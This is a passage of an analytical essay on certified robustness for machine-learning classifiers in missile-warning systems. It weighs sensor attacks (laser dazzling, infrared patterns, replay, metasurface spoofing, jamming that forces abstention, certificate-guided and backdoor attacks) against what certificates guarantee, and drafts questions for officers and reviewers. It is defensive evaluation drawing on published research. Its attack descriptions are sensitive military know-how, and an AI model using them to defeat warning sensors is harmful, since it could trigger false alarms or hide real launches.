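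Cryptographic authentication protects the data after the sensor has recorded them. The satellite uses a secret key to compute a short code, or tag, from each frame and its serial number. The ground station checks the tag and rejects the frame if the frame or its number has changed. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing. The receiver can also detect an old frame that someone sends again, if it keeps track of the serial numbers it has already accepted. The two copies that the warning network sends by different routes would carry the same number, so the receiver could discard one instead of mistaking it for a new event.

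The guarantee depends on keeping the key secret and on where the tags are checked. An intruder inside the satellite could obtain valid tags for false frames. An intruder between the ground station's check and the crew's screen could alter data that had already passed the check. To extend the guarantee to the screen, each computer in the chain would need to sign its own output, and the display would need to reject anything unsigned.

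Authenticating sensor data might have prevented the false alarm that an exercise tape caused in November 1979. If exercises and live sensors had used different keys, the display could have rejected the tape's data instead of showing it as live warnings. Authentication would not have prevented the false alarm of September 1983, because the Soviet satellites recorded real sunlight and their frames would have carried valid tags.

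## Testing whether a real attack stays inside the certified set

A certificate guarantees a label only if the attack stays inside the certified set. The proof assumes this condition, so we need physical analysis and measurements to determine whether a particular laser or jammer meets it. The same applies to the assumption that an attack deceives at most q sensors.

### A check in four steps

Suppose a classifier has the brightness certificate from the earlier example, which covers any uniform brightness shift of up to 0.47 in the invented infrared frame, as long as no pixel saturates. The background is at 0.1 and a plume is at 0.5, so the largest permitted shift leaves the plume just below the maximum. The classifier's makers want to know whether the certificate covers laser light that scatters inside the telescope and brightens the whole frame uniformly.

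1. They name the physical quantity the attacker controls. In this case it is the laser's power, P. The attacker affects the frame's brightness only through the sensor, so brightness is the wrong quantity to start from.
2. They model the path from that quantity to the classifier's input. The beam spreads on its way to the satellite, the telescope collects some of the light and scatters it, the detector turns it into pixel values, and software rescales those values.
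3. They compute the change in the input. If every stage is proportional, the shift is P × g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄, with one factor each for propagation, optics, detector and processing. Suppose this comes to 0.35.
4. They compare the change with the certified set, after allowing for the model's own error.

The shift of 0.35 is below 0.47, but the four factors are estimates. If each could be 5 per cent higher, the shift could reach 0.35 × 1.05⁴, or 0.43, which is still inside the set. If each could be 10 per cent higher, the shift could reach 0.51, and the makers can't claim that the certificate covers the attack.

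The comparison also has to include the full shape of the attack. Suppose the laser instead makes a bright spot, and the certificate covers a patch of 9 by 9 pixels. The spot saturates only the 13 pixels nearest its centre, which fit inside the patch. Beyond them, the added light falls with the inverse square of the distance from the centre, so pixels just outside the patch still brighten by up to 0.14, and a patch certificate allows no change there. The light outside the patch has an L2 size of about 1.3, more than twice the earlier certified radius of 0.58. An engineer who compared only the saturated area with the patch would wrongly conclude that the certificate covered the attack.

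### Signals the sensor was never meant to measure

The product in step 3 assumes that every stage responds in proportion to its input. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews how sensors violate this assumption. The simplest way is saturation. Another is a non-linear response, in which the output contains a term proportional to the square of the input. Two strong signals at frequencies the sensor should ignore can then produce a third signal that the sensor does record, at the difference between their frequencies.

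A third kind of error comes from sampling. A detector that takes 100 readings a second records a signal oscillating 103 times a second as one oscillating three times a second. If the engineers assumed that the detector ignored such fast signals, their model would predict no change in the input, and the comparison with the certified set would be meaningless.

Sensors can also respond to kinds of energy they were not designed to measure. Sound at the right pitch can shake a motion sensor so that it reports false movement, and laser light can make a microphone record speech. In such cases the check goes wrong at step 1, because nobody has listed the quantity the attacker controls.

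Xiao and colleagues note that other researchers doubt many of these attacks are practical outside a laboratory. That doubt is reasonable, but the makers should still test their own detector. They can measure saturation, non-linearity and sampling errors on a workbench without knowing anything about the adversary.

### How wrong the model can be

Physical experiments show how well models of this kind match reality. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected patterns onto traffic signs with an inexpensive infrared lamp. People can't see the light, but cameras without an infrared filter record it. To design the patterns on a computer, they modelled each colour in the lit photograph as its ordinary value plus a multiple of the red value. They determined the multiple by photographing signs under lighting from 100 to 6,000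 lux, roughly the range between a dim room and an overcast day.

They then tested ten patterns for each of five goals, such as making the classifier read a speed limit of 100 as 30. In a basement, with the camera in its standard position a few metres from the sign, all ten patterns worked for every goal. In a car park, nine of the ten worked for one goal, eight for another, and all ten for the other three. From a car moving at up to 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 79.8 to 99.4 per cent of frames, depending on the goal and speed. If the patterns count as independent trials, ten successes out of ten show with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is at least 74 per cent.

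The more useful result for a defender is the comparison between simulated and real light. Attacks succeeded on 88 to 94 per cent of images with simulated light and on all of the images with real light. Zimmer and colleagues therefore regard their model as a close worst case. It is a worst case for the attacker, who can expect reality to go better than the simulation. A defender needs the opposite error. If a model understates the effect of the light, engineers may place an attack inside the certified set when it is really outside. (A success rate doesn't measure the change in the input, so these figures show only the likely direction of the error and not its size.)

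Among certified defences, they considered PatchCleanser, which uses double masking, and ruled it out by argument without testing it. The infrared pattern covers the whole sign, so no mask can hide the pattern and leave enough of the sign to read. A certificate for patches smaller than the sign therefore doesn't cover the attack. A small L2 ball probably wouldn't contain it either. For example, in a hypothetical 32 by 32 image, raising the red value by 0.2 in half the pixels is an L2 change of 4.5, about eight times the radius of 0.58.

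Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's error more directly in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*. They attacked a Wi-Fi system that detects people's movements from changes in radio signals. They used a metasurface, a flat panel of 256 small reflectors that a computer can switch between two states, to imitate the reflections of a moving person in an empty room. The attack resembles a false radar echo, although the equipment and distances are very different.

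In one version of the attack, the researchers built a replica of the target's setup in another room, worked out the panel's settings there and then moved the panel to the target room. To test the replica, they ran the same settings in both rooms and compared the signals. The correlation was 0.73. Repeated measurements in the target room had a correlation of 0.96, which a perfect replica would have matched.

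The target's classifier had learned five activities from 30 genuine recordings of each, and it labelled 92 per cent of genuine test recordings correctly. It gave the intended label to 34 per cent of the fakes prepared in the replica, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the attackers instead placed an extra antenna in the target room, 58 per cent of the fakes got the intended label. The replica's error explains only part of the lower score, because the classifier correctly labelled 47 per cent of genuine movements recorded in the replica.

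Kortz and colleagues also report each fake's difference from the genuine recording in a form that converts to an L2 distance. In a separate laboratory test with precise instruments, the difference between a fake clap and the genuine one had on average 26.7 dB less energy than the genuine signal, so the distance was about 5 per cent of that signal's norm. The invented radar certificate covered any disturbance at least 24.7 dB weaker than the echo. A certificate of the same relative size around the genuine clap would therefore cover this fake and guarantee it the label "clap". This fake had failed the researchers' own strict test, because the target could distinguish it from a repeated measurement.

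Zimmer and colleagues attacked classifiers without certificates, as did Kortz and colleagues, so neither study tested a physical attack on a certified classifier. The study of certified traffic-sign classifiers described earlier didn't either, because its patches were digital.

### From the classifier's input to the system's decision

A check that ends at the classifier's input may still say little about the warning system. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs that combine a camera with a radar. They corrupted recorded driving data on a computer, one sensor at a time, so this was not a physical experiment. Blurring the camera image at a middle setting lowered one program's detection score from 0.473 to 0.361. Deleting 70 per cent of the radar's points lowered the same program's score only from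 0.575 to 0.559. (The starting scores differ between the two tests.)

They attribute the difference to how the programs work. Two of the five detect objects, and programs of that kind commonly find objects in the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match. The other three estimate depth. The experiment shows that a system with two sensors may depend mostly on one. It doesn't show that radars are harder to deceive than cameras, because an amount of blur and a share of deleted points have no common unit. The experiment also started from points that the radar's own software had already extracted, so it bypassed the antenna and the receiver. A missile-warning system that combined infrared and radar would need its own test of this kind.

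Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, review 121 papers and stress that fooling one component doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Later software may discard the false reading or make it more harmful. For example, it is difficult to create a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar, but they argue that one farther away could still make the car brake hard if it moves steadily and the car's software predicts a collision.

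Missile-warning software predicts where a missile will land as well as labelling it. In a simple invented case, a deception that changes a missile's measured speed by 10 metres per second shifts its predicted position 25 minutes later by 15 km. The false reading might be well inside a certified set for the label "missile" and still make the predicted impact point wrong.

### RAND's doubts about laboratory attacks

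Many attacks that work on a computer fail in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tried to hide a Jeep from a drone with printed patterns. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the three detection programs. Adding the patterns digitally cut detection to nearly zero. But when they attached printed patterns to the Jeep or placed them along its route, the effect disappeared once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

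A pattern has to grow with distance to fill the same number of pixels. They estimated that at realistic military ranges it would have to be at least the size of a football field. They also calculated that an attack that worked on 99 per cent of video frames would still reveal the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it.

The traffic-sign experiment makes that last argument less reassuring. In one drive, the classifier gave the attacker's label in all but one of 163 frames, and Zimmer and colleagues point out that a single odd frame looks like an ordinary error. That attack changed a label, whereas a hidden launch would be closer to the Jeep case, in which the attack hid an object. Still, one brief detection among many blank frames might also look like glare. Whether the software kept that detection would depend on how often it produces similar ones when there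 is no launch.

The RAND team found that cruder methods often work better than carefully designed attacks. In a test of software that identifies speakers, a carefully designed attack lowered accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent. Adding static lowered it to 56 per cent, and slightly reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. The team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from artificial intelligence pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies.

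This is good evidence that an adversary would seldom use a tiny, well-designed disturbance, and it supports Gilmer and colleagues in the dispute over norm balls. But it doesn't help show that real attacks stay inside a certified set. If subtle attacks are impractical, an adversary will turn to stronger and simpler ones, which are more likely to fall outside a small norm ball. The RAND study also covers only attempts to hide something. Zhang and colleagues left decoys and false detections for future work, although a warning officer has to worry about false detections as much as missed ones.

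No number of failed attacks with particular methods can establish a certificate's condition, because that condition is a claim about everything the attacker might do. If a test team tries one method 30 times in the same circumstances and fails every time, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the method's true success rate in those circumstances is below about 10 per cent. That limit doesn't apply to a different method, a better-equipped team or different weather.

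Feasibility also changes over time, as it did during RAND's study. At first, the designed attack on speech software didn't work reliably over the air. By the time RAND's team wrote their report, other researchers had demonstrated a method that succeeded over the air in 70 to 100 per cent of laboratory tests and needed no inside knowledge of the software. The team warned that such attacks could be approaching military relevance, though most of the tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

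### From road signs to satellites and radars

The success rates from these experiments don't apply to missile warning, because nearly every factor in the four-step check differs. The traffic-sign camera was a few metres from its target, while a satellite in geosynchronous orbit is about 36,000 km up. Car makers often leave out the filter that blocks near-infrared light, whereas the makers of a warning satellite choose which wavelengths reach the detector. A Wi-Fi sensor relies on steady transmissions from another device, but a radar sends its own pulses and can vary them.

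Greater distance makes some attacks harder and leaves others unaffected. Printed patterns fail at long range because cameras can't resolve them. A heat source that imitates a plume only has to put enough light into a few pixels. With radar, distance weakens the echoes from a real object and a reflector beside it equally, so a reflector that travels with a missile is just as effective far away.

Road experiments can still disprove a general claim. Equipment that cost less than 50 dollars worked with every pattern when the camera was in its standard indoor position, which counts against the claim that physical attacks never work as well as digital ones. The experiments also suggest testing a warning sensor by recording the difference between a prediction and a measurement of the real equipment.

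Much of that testing can be done before a satellite is launched. Its makers can shine a calibrated light into the telescope at many angles and measure how the light scatters, when pixels saturate and what the software does with the result. Radar engineers can feed known signals into the receiver. These tests use the actual hardware to measure the four-step check's factors for optics, detector and processing. Textbook physics supplies most of the factor for propagation, but the attacker's power, P, remains unknown.

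### Limits that last and limits that expire

Some limits on an attacker come from physics. For example, a device can't answer a radar pulse before the pulse arrives. Other limits are estimates of what the adversary owns, such as a laser's power or the number of jammers, and these may be accurate when made but wrong a year later.

| Limit on the attack | What it rests on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
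| A repeater can't answer a pulse early | Speed of light | Nothing, while the pulse pattern stays unpredictable |
| A pixel can't exceed its maximum value | The detector's design | A different detector |
| A laser beam spreads by at least a certain angle | Laws of optics and the size of the adversary's mirror | A wider mirror |
| The laser delivers at most a certain power | Estimate of the adversary's equipment | A more powerful laser |
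| The jammer covers only certain frequencies | Estimate of the adversary's equipment | A jammer with a wider range |
| The adversary can deceive only one sensor at a time | Estimate of equipment and planning | More equipment or better coordination |

No pixel can exceed its maximum value, so an attack can never brighten the invented frame beyond full saturation. But that limit is far beyond the certified radius, so it is too loose to show that a real attack stays inside the certified set.

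Physics and the adversary's equipment both limit how intense a laser beam can be at the satellite. The adversary can't change the law that makes a beam spread, but a wider mirror reduces the spreading. Doubling the mirror's width can halve the beam's width at the satellite, and the same laser then delivers four times as much light per square metre.

The traffic-sign experiment shows how a limit on an attack can become outdated. In early tests, Zimmer and colleagues used a 5-watt lamp, and the attack worked in ambient light of up to 300 lux. With a 12-watt lamp of a different wavelength, it worked at up to 1,100 lux. A car maker who had assumed that the attack was impossible above 300 lux would have been wrong once an attacker used the second lamp. The Wi-Fi panel has a similar limit because it works only in the frequency band it was designed for. Kortz and colleagues suggest that a sensor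 could be protected by hopping outside that band, but a panel with a wider band would weaken this defence.

Engineers can calculate how soon an attack might fall outside the certified set. In the brightness example, with an error of 5 per cent in each factor, the shift could reach 0.43, and the certificate covers 0.47. The attack therefore stays inside the set if the adversary's laser is up to about 10 per cent more powerful than estimated. If the power available to the adversary grows by 20 per cent a year, that margin lasts about six months. After that, the proof will still be correct and the software will still display the same radius, but the attack may no longer be inside the set.

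The L2 size of a jamming disturbance grows only with the square root of the jammer's power, so more power weakens a jamming certificate more slowly than a brightness certificate. A tenfold rise in jammer power would cut the 5.8 km in the earlier radar example to 1.8 km. For both kinds of certificate, someone has to repeat the comparison whenever the estimate changes.

The makers can prepare for this by calculating the largest P that the certified set allows and publishing it in watts beside the radius. Intelligence analysts can't judge whether an adversary can produce a brightness shift of 0.47 in a particular sensor, but they can estimate a laser's power. They could compare the published figure with estimates such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2022 forecast about Chinese lasers.

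## What a certificate tells a warning officer

A published limit on laser power helps the people who decide whether to accept a warning system. But the officer on duty has to judge a single event within minutes and pass that judgement to people who will act on it.

### The judgement and its deadline

Public sources give only a rough idea of how long the officer has. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) describe a fictional sergeant at Buckley in 2028, trained to evaluate and report a warning in less than two minutes. They based the scene on open sources, and it fits their wider timeline, in which the United States has about 30 minutes from warning to retaliation. The launch sequence takes at least five of those minutes, leaving at most 25 for detection, the operator's assessment, the call to the president and the decision. In *Seconds Matter*, a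 Space Force profile of an officer in the squadron that runs the strategic mission, Ayre (2026) writes that timelines on the operations floor shrink from minutes to seconds once tracks begin to appear.

Warnings also carry a level of confidence. Falcone and colleagues write that the White House gets an alert when sensor data indicate a "medium or high confidence" of a threat, but they don't give percentages for either level. A certified radius can't supply them, because no formula converts it into confidence that missiles are on their way.

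SI 534-16, the 2011 instruction, sets different standards for strategic and theatre warning reports. Strategic warning must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. For theatre warning, the instruction describes a strategy called "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports in exchange for speed because short-range missiles arrive so soon. Hayes doubts that the strategic standard is realistic. He argues that real information is normally degraded, and that a system designed on the assumption that it is unambiguous is "likely often misleading if not delusional". An officer ordered to be unambiguous has good reason to welcome the word "certified", so its exact meaning is important.

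The same instruction defines the errors a crew can make. A false report is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the release criteria, and the crew must cancel it immediately. A mission failure occurs when an event meets the criteria but no operator releases a report of it. Mistyping means assigning a real missile to the wrong category. These definitions come from the procedures for the Theater Event System, so they are only a guide to how strategic crews count errors.

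A valid certificate can accompany any of these errors. If a replay is certified as "launch" and the crew releases a report, it is a false report. Certifying a real missile as "no launch" can lead to a mission failure. A label with the wrong missile type can also be as stable as the correct label.

### The certificate in one sentence

For the worked radius of 0.58, an exact translation would be:

> The software certified that the smoothed classifier labels every frame at an L2 distance of less than 0.58 from the received frame as "launch". The certification procedure issues an invalid certificate in at most one run in 1,000.

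The sentence leaves out three things the officer needs to know: whether "launch" is the right label, whether someone had already manipulated the frame, and whether a launch occurred. Even a correct label doesn't establish that a launch occurred if "correct" only means that the frame looks like one.

The figure of one in 1,000 in Cohen and colleagues' guarantee describes how often the sampling procedure goes wrong. It doesn't mean that the officer can be 99.9 per cent sure of a launch.

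The word "certified" also does not always refer to the frame on the screen. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, distinguish between offline and online certification. In offline certification, engineers certify a set of test inputs before the system enters service and report an average. In online certification, the software computes a new certificate for each live input. Only an online certificate supports the sentence above. An offline result applies to live data only if that data resembles the test data, and an adversary can prevent this.

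### Manipulated inputs with valid certificates

Even specialists sometimes claim too much for certificates. Lorenz and colleagues write that an online certificate can guarantee that no attacker manipulated the input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain why this is wrong in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. Researchers usually describe the radius as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example, which suggests that the input itself is clean. But the proof only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If an attacker has already pushed the input deep into a wrong label's region, that nearest input may be the clean original.

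The confusion arises partly from how researchers test certificates. Unlike a warning officer, they know the true label of each test image and know that nobody has tampered with it, so the nearest change of label really would be an error.

Cullen and colleagues illustrate the point with a classifier that ignores its input and always assigns the same label a probability of 0.75. At a noise level of 0.25, the smoothing formula would certify every frame, even a blank one, at a radius of about 0.17. If the label were "no launch" and 990 of 1,000 test frames contained no launch, the classifier's certified accuracy at that radius would be 99 per cent, although it would miss all ten launches.

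That classifier is useless by design, but *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that the problem also affects useful classifiers. Its attack made smooth changes to photographs, large in the L2 norm, that left the pictures looking natural. The changes were chosen so that the classifier would give noisy copies of a picture the same wrong label. For every test photograph on which the smoothed classifier gave an answer, the less restricted version of the attack found a change that made it give a wrong label. As Ghiasi and colleagues point out, the certificates were valid, because no small change to the altered photographs would have changed the wrong labels.

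The results are mixed on whether altered images have noticeably smaller radii than natural ones, which would help a warning officer spot them. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, altered images had a larger average radius than natural ones at all four noise levels (0.65 against 0.47 at a σ of 0.50). On ImageNet, the averages were nearly equal at a σ of 0.25, and at 0.50 the altered images had the smaller average, 0.38 against 0.61. The ImageNet results contradict the paper's general claim that altered images had larger radii on average. However, the ImageNet attack tried only ten target labels, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

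Even on ImageNet, the gap in radii would be a poor basis for an alarm. If the radii in both groups were normally distributed with the reported averages and spreads, a threshold that accepted 99 per cent of natural images would also accept about 93 per cent of altered ones.

These attacks changed digital images and relied on detailed knowledge of the classifier, so they are a better model of an intruder in the ground station than of a laser or jammer. A replay needs no such knowledge, because the recording already has the features that produced the original launch's certificate.

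### What a certificate does rule out

A certificate still excludes a specific class of attacks. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski describe it in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) as a signal that the label can be trusted under the stated threat model, even if someone has altered the input. As in the earlier example of an alarm that compares two copies of each frame, an original less than 0.58 away from the input would have received the same label, so the officer can conclude, apart from sampling error, that no alteration smaller than 0.58 produced it.

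Cullen and colleagues accept this where the attacker's changes are known to stay within the radius. They agree with the other group on the mathematics and concede that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They object mainly that people will hear "guarantee", assume the problem is solved and neglect other defences.

The reply's value for missile warning depends on whether something keeps the attacker within the radius. The two-copy alarm can do this inside the ground system, but it doesn't limit a jammer or a laser.

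### How far a certificate should change the odds

When an officer has ruled out everything except a real launch and a replay, and considers them equally likely, a certificate helps tell them apart only if one receives certificates more often than the other. If both receive them equally often, the odds stay at 1 to 1, however large the certified radius.

An imperfect replay might be certified less often than a real launch. Suppose 95 of 100 launches and 80 of 100 replays are certified. A certificate then makes the odds of a launch 95 to 80, or about 1.19 to 1. The officer's probability rises from 50 to 54 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify moving from medium to high confidence.

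A missing certificate would be more informative. Five launches and 20 replays lack one, so the odds of a launch fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. This partly supports Cullen and colleagues' view that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information. But "reliable" is too strong, because faint plumes will often not receive certificates and many methods fail to certify labels that are stable.

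The 80 per cent also depends on which replays the engineers tested. An adversary who replays only clear recordings might get a certificate every time. The odds of a launch after a certificate would then be 95 to 100, or slightly against, and a missing certificate would be evidence of a launch.

Successive frames from the same event are closely related, so if the first frame of a replay is clear enough to be certified, the next nine probably are too. The officer should therefore count the ten certificates as little more than one piece of evidence. If they were independent, they would multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times and raise them to about 5.6 to 1.

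### Invalid certificates and waiting times

With an error probability of 0.001 and 1,000 certificates a day, a crew should expect up to one invalid certificate a day on average. Strictly, the error probability applies to each run of the procedure, including runs that end in abstention. If the software needs 1,100 runs to issue 1,000 certificates, the limit on that average rises to 1.1.

An invalid certificate overstates the radius, but the label may still be right. Cutting the error probability to one in a million, with the same 100,000 votes, would shrink the radius in the worked example by only about one per cent. The crew would then expect at most one invalid certificate in roughly three years.

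Certification time is harder to reduce. A computer that runs the classifier 10,000 times a second needs 10 seconds to certify one input with 100,000 noisy copies. That is within two minutes for a single event, but twice the five-second limit in the Pentagon notice that Peck reported. If 12 events arrive together and one computer handles them in turn, the last certificate takes two minutes. The computer could certify at most 8,640 inputs in a day, so it couldn't check each of a million warm spots.

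More computers would shorten the queue. A run of 10,000 copies would take one second, but the largest radius it could certify would be smaller. A designer could also show the label first and add the certificate later. The officer may have sent the report by then, so the screen should mark the certificate as pending rather than leave a blank that looks like a failed check.

Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a much faster alternative, which replaces the computationally intensive certificate with a simple test adjusted on sample data. In an ImageNet experiment at a radius of 0.14, certifying each image took one run of the classifier instead of 1,950, and choosing the label took another 50. The share of images certified fell from 70 to 56 per cent.

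The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. It limits wrong approvals, meaning accepted inputs whose labels an attacker has changed, only on average over many inputs, to 5 per cent in that experiment. It does not cover a particular input or label, and an officer judging one event needs a guarantee for that event. If only one input in 1,000 is a real launch, the average could stay below 5 per cent even if an attacker changed every launch to "no launch" and the test approved every one. The method also assumes that the sample data resemble the clean inputs the system will receive, which is hard to ensure for an attack that has never happened.

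### When the classifier abstains

An abstention means that the classifier gave no answer, not that there was no launch, and the screen must make the difference obvious. If the officer overlooks an event that meets the release criteria because the classifier abstained, that is a mission failure.

Lorenz and colleagues point out that every system with this option needs a fallback, often a person, and that an attacker can force the system to use that fallback. They demonstrated this by tampering with the classifier's training. A jammer might achieve a similar effect without access to the software or knowledge of which label would have won. Extra noise hides the features that the base classifier relies on, so its votes split among labels and the system can't certify a prediction.

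A minimum radius makes it easier for interference to leave an event uncertified. Suppose a warning centre ignores certificates with a radius below 0.50. At a σ of 0.25, a lower bound of 99 per cent on the share of votes for "launch" gives a radius of 0.58, which passes. If interference lowers the bound to 95 per cent, the radius falls to 0.41, and the system treats the event as uncertified even though the votes are still overwhelmingly for "launch".

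The effect of abstentions on the crew depends on how many cases the crew can review by hand. If the software checks 1,000 candidate events a day and abstains on 1 per cent, the crew has ten to review. If jamming raises the abstention rate to 50 per cent, it has 500. At two minutes each, these would take one person almost 17 hours, and they might all arrive within an hour.

An officer also needs access to the underlying data to resolve an abstention independently. In the scene that Falcone and colleagues describe, the sergeant used to compare each warning with the sensor's settings and output, but modernisation has made the raw data inaccessible. Keeping the raw frame, the count of saturated pixels and the output of conventional software available to the officer would make the abstention useful.

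A sudden rise in abstentions may indicate interference. The 2011 instruction offers a model for reporting it. When the status of a theatre warning element changes for more than two minutes, its crew must immediately report the outage, the cause and the expected time of recovery. A learned classifier that keeps abstaining is also effectively out of service, and commanders should know this before they interpret a lack of warnings.

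Strong interference doesn't always produce abstention, since a fully dazzled frame can still receive a certified "no launch".

### A certified "no launch"

A wrong "no launch" is especially hard to correct because it normally produces no report, so nobody has a reason to look again. A false "launch" prompts colleagues to look at the event, the radars may later contradict it, and the crew can cancel the report.

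A certificate can make a wrong "no launch" label last longer. In an invented example, a plume covers nine pixels and each brightens by 0.01 a second. If the empty frame has a certified radius of 0.58 for "no launch", the plume stays inside the certified ball for 19 seconds. During that time, evidence of a launch grows in the data, but the proof guarantees that the label will not change. The certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested had the same fault.

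Engineers can use the certified radius to check for missed launches. If the system is supposed to detect a plume that raises nine pixels by 0.1 each, the frames with and without the plume are 0.3 apart in L2 distance. A certified "no launch" radius of more than 0.3 around the empty frame then shows that the classifier will miss that plume, so a larger radius for this label can be proof of a defect.

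Falcone and colleagues note that a system watching for rare attacks will nearly always be right when it reports no attack, which can lead operators to overestimate its accuracy. They call this overconfidence automation bias. Showing a certificate beside each "no launch" report would probably strengthen the bias, so it is safer to keep those certificates in the engineers' records and off the officer's screen. A certified "no launch" from the infrared classifier should never be grounds for dismissing a radar track.

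### A statement for the officer

An officer with less than two minutes can't study a proof. The screen needs a line that the officer can read at a glance, such as:

> LAUNCH. Label stable under small data changes only. Does not cover decoys, replay or dazzling. Do not raise confidence because of this certificate.

Training material should give the full version. With the invented numbers, it might read:

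> The software labeled the frame it received at 14:02:07 as "launch". It would give the same label to every frame less than 0.58 away in the L2 norm. The procedure behind this statement fails in at most one run in 1,000. The certificate covers a change of 0.009 in every pixel at once, but not the saturation of a single background pixel. It does not prove that the label is right, that the frame is genuine or that a launch occurred.

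Before accepting such a statement, a reviewer should put these questions to the makers:

1. Does the certificate apply to the live frame, or is it an average from a test? If it is live, does the guarantee hold for each frame or only over many frames?
2. Is the label on the screen the one that the software certified? A smoothing certificate doesn't cover the base classifier's label.
3. How often do real launches, replays, decoys and dazzled frames receive certificates? Without these rates, nobody can say how far a certificate should change the odds.
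4. What is the certified accuracy for launches alone, and for the faintest launches the system must detect? An overall figure can hide a classifier that nearly always answers "no launch".
5. Does any "no launch" radius exceed the distance to the faintest plume that the system must detect?
6. What keeps an attacker inside the certified set, and when did someone last check that limit against current intelligence?
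7. How long does the certificate take when many events arrive together, and what does the officer see in the meantime?
8. What happens when the classifier abstains? The makers should show that a crew can handle the cases with the raw data available, at the abstention rate they expect under jamming.
9. Who can read the certificates and the vote shares? Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used certificates to guide an attack and reduced the median size of the alterations needed by more than 10 per cent compared with similar attacks.
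10. Have officers practised with certified false alarms and certified misses? If every certified label in training is correct, officers will learn to treat the certificate as confirmation.
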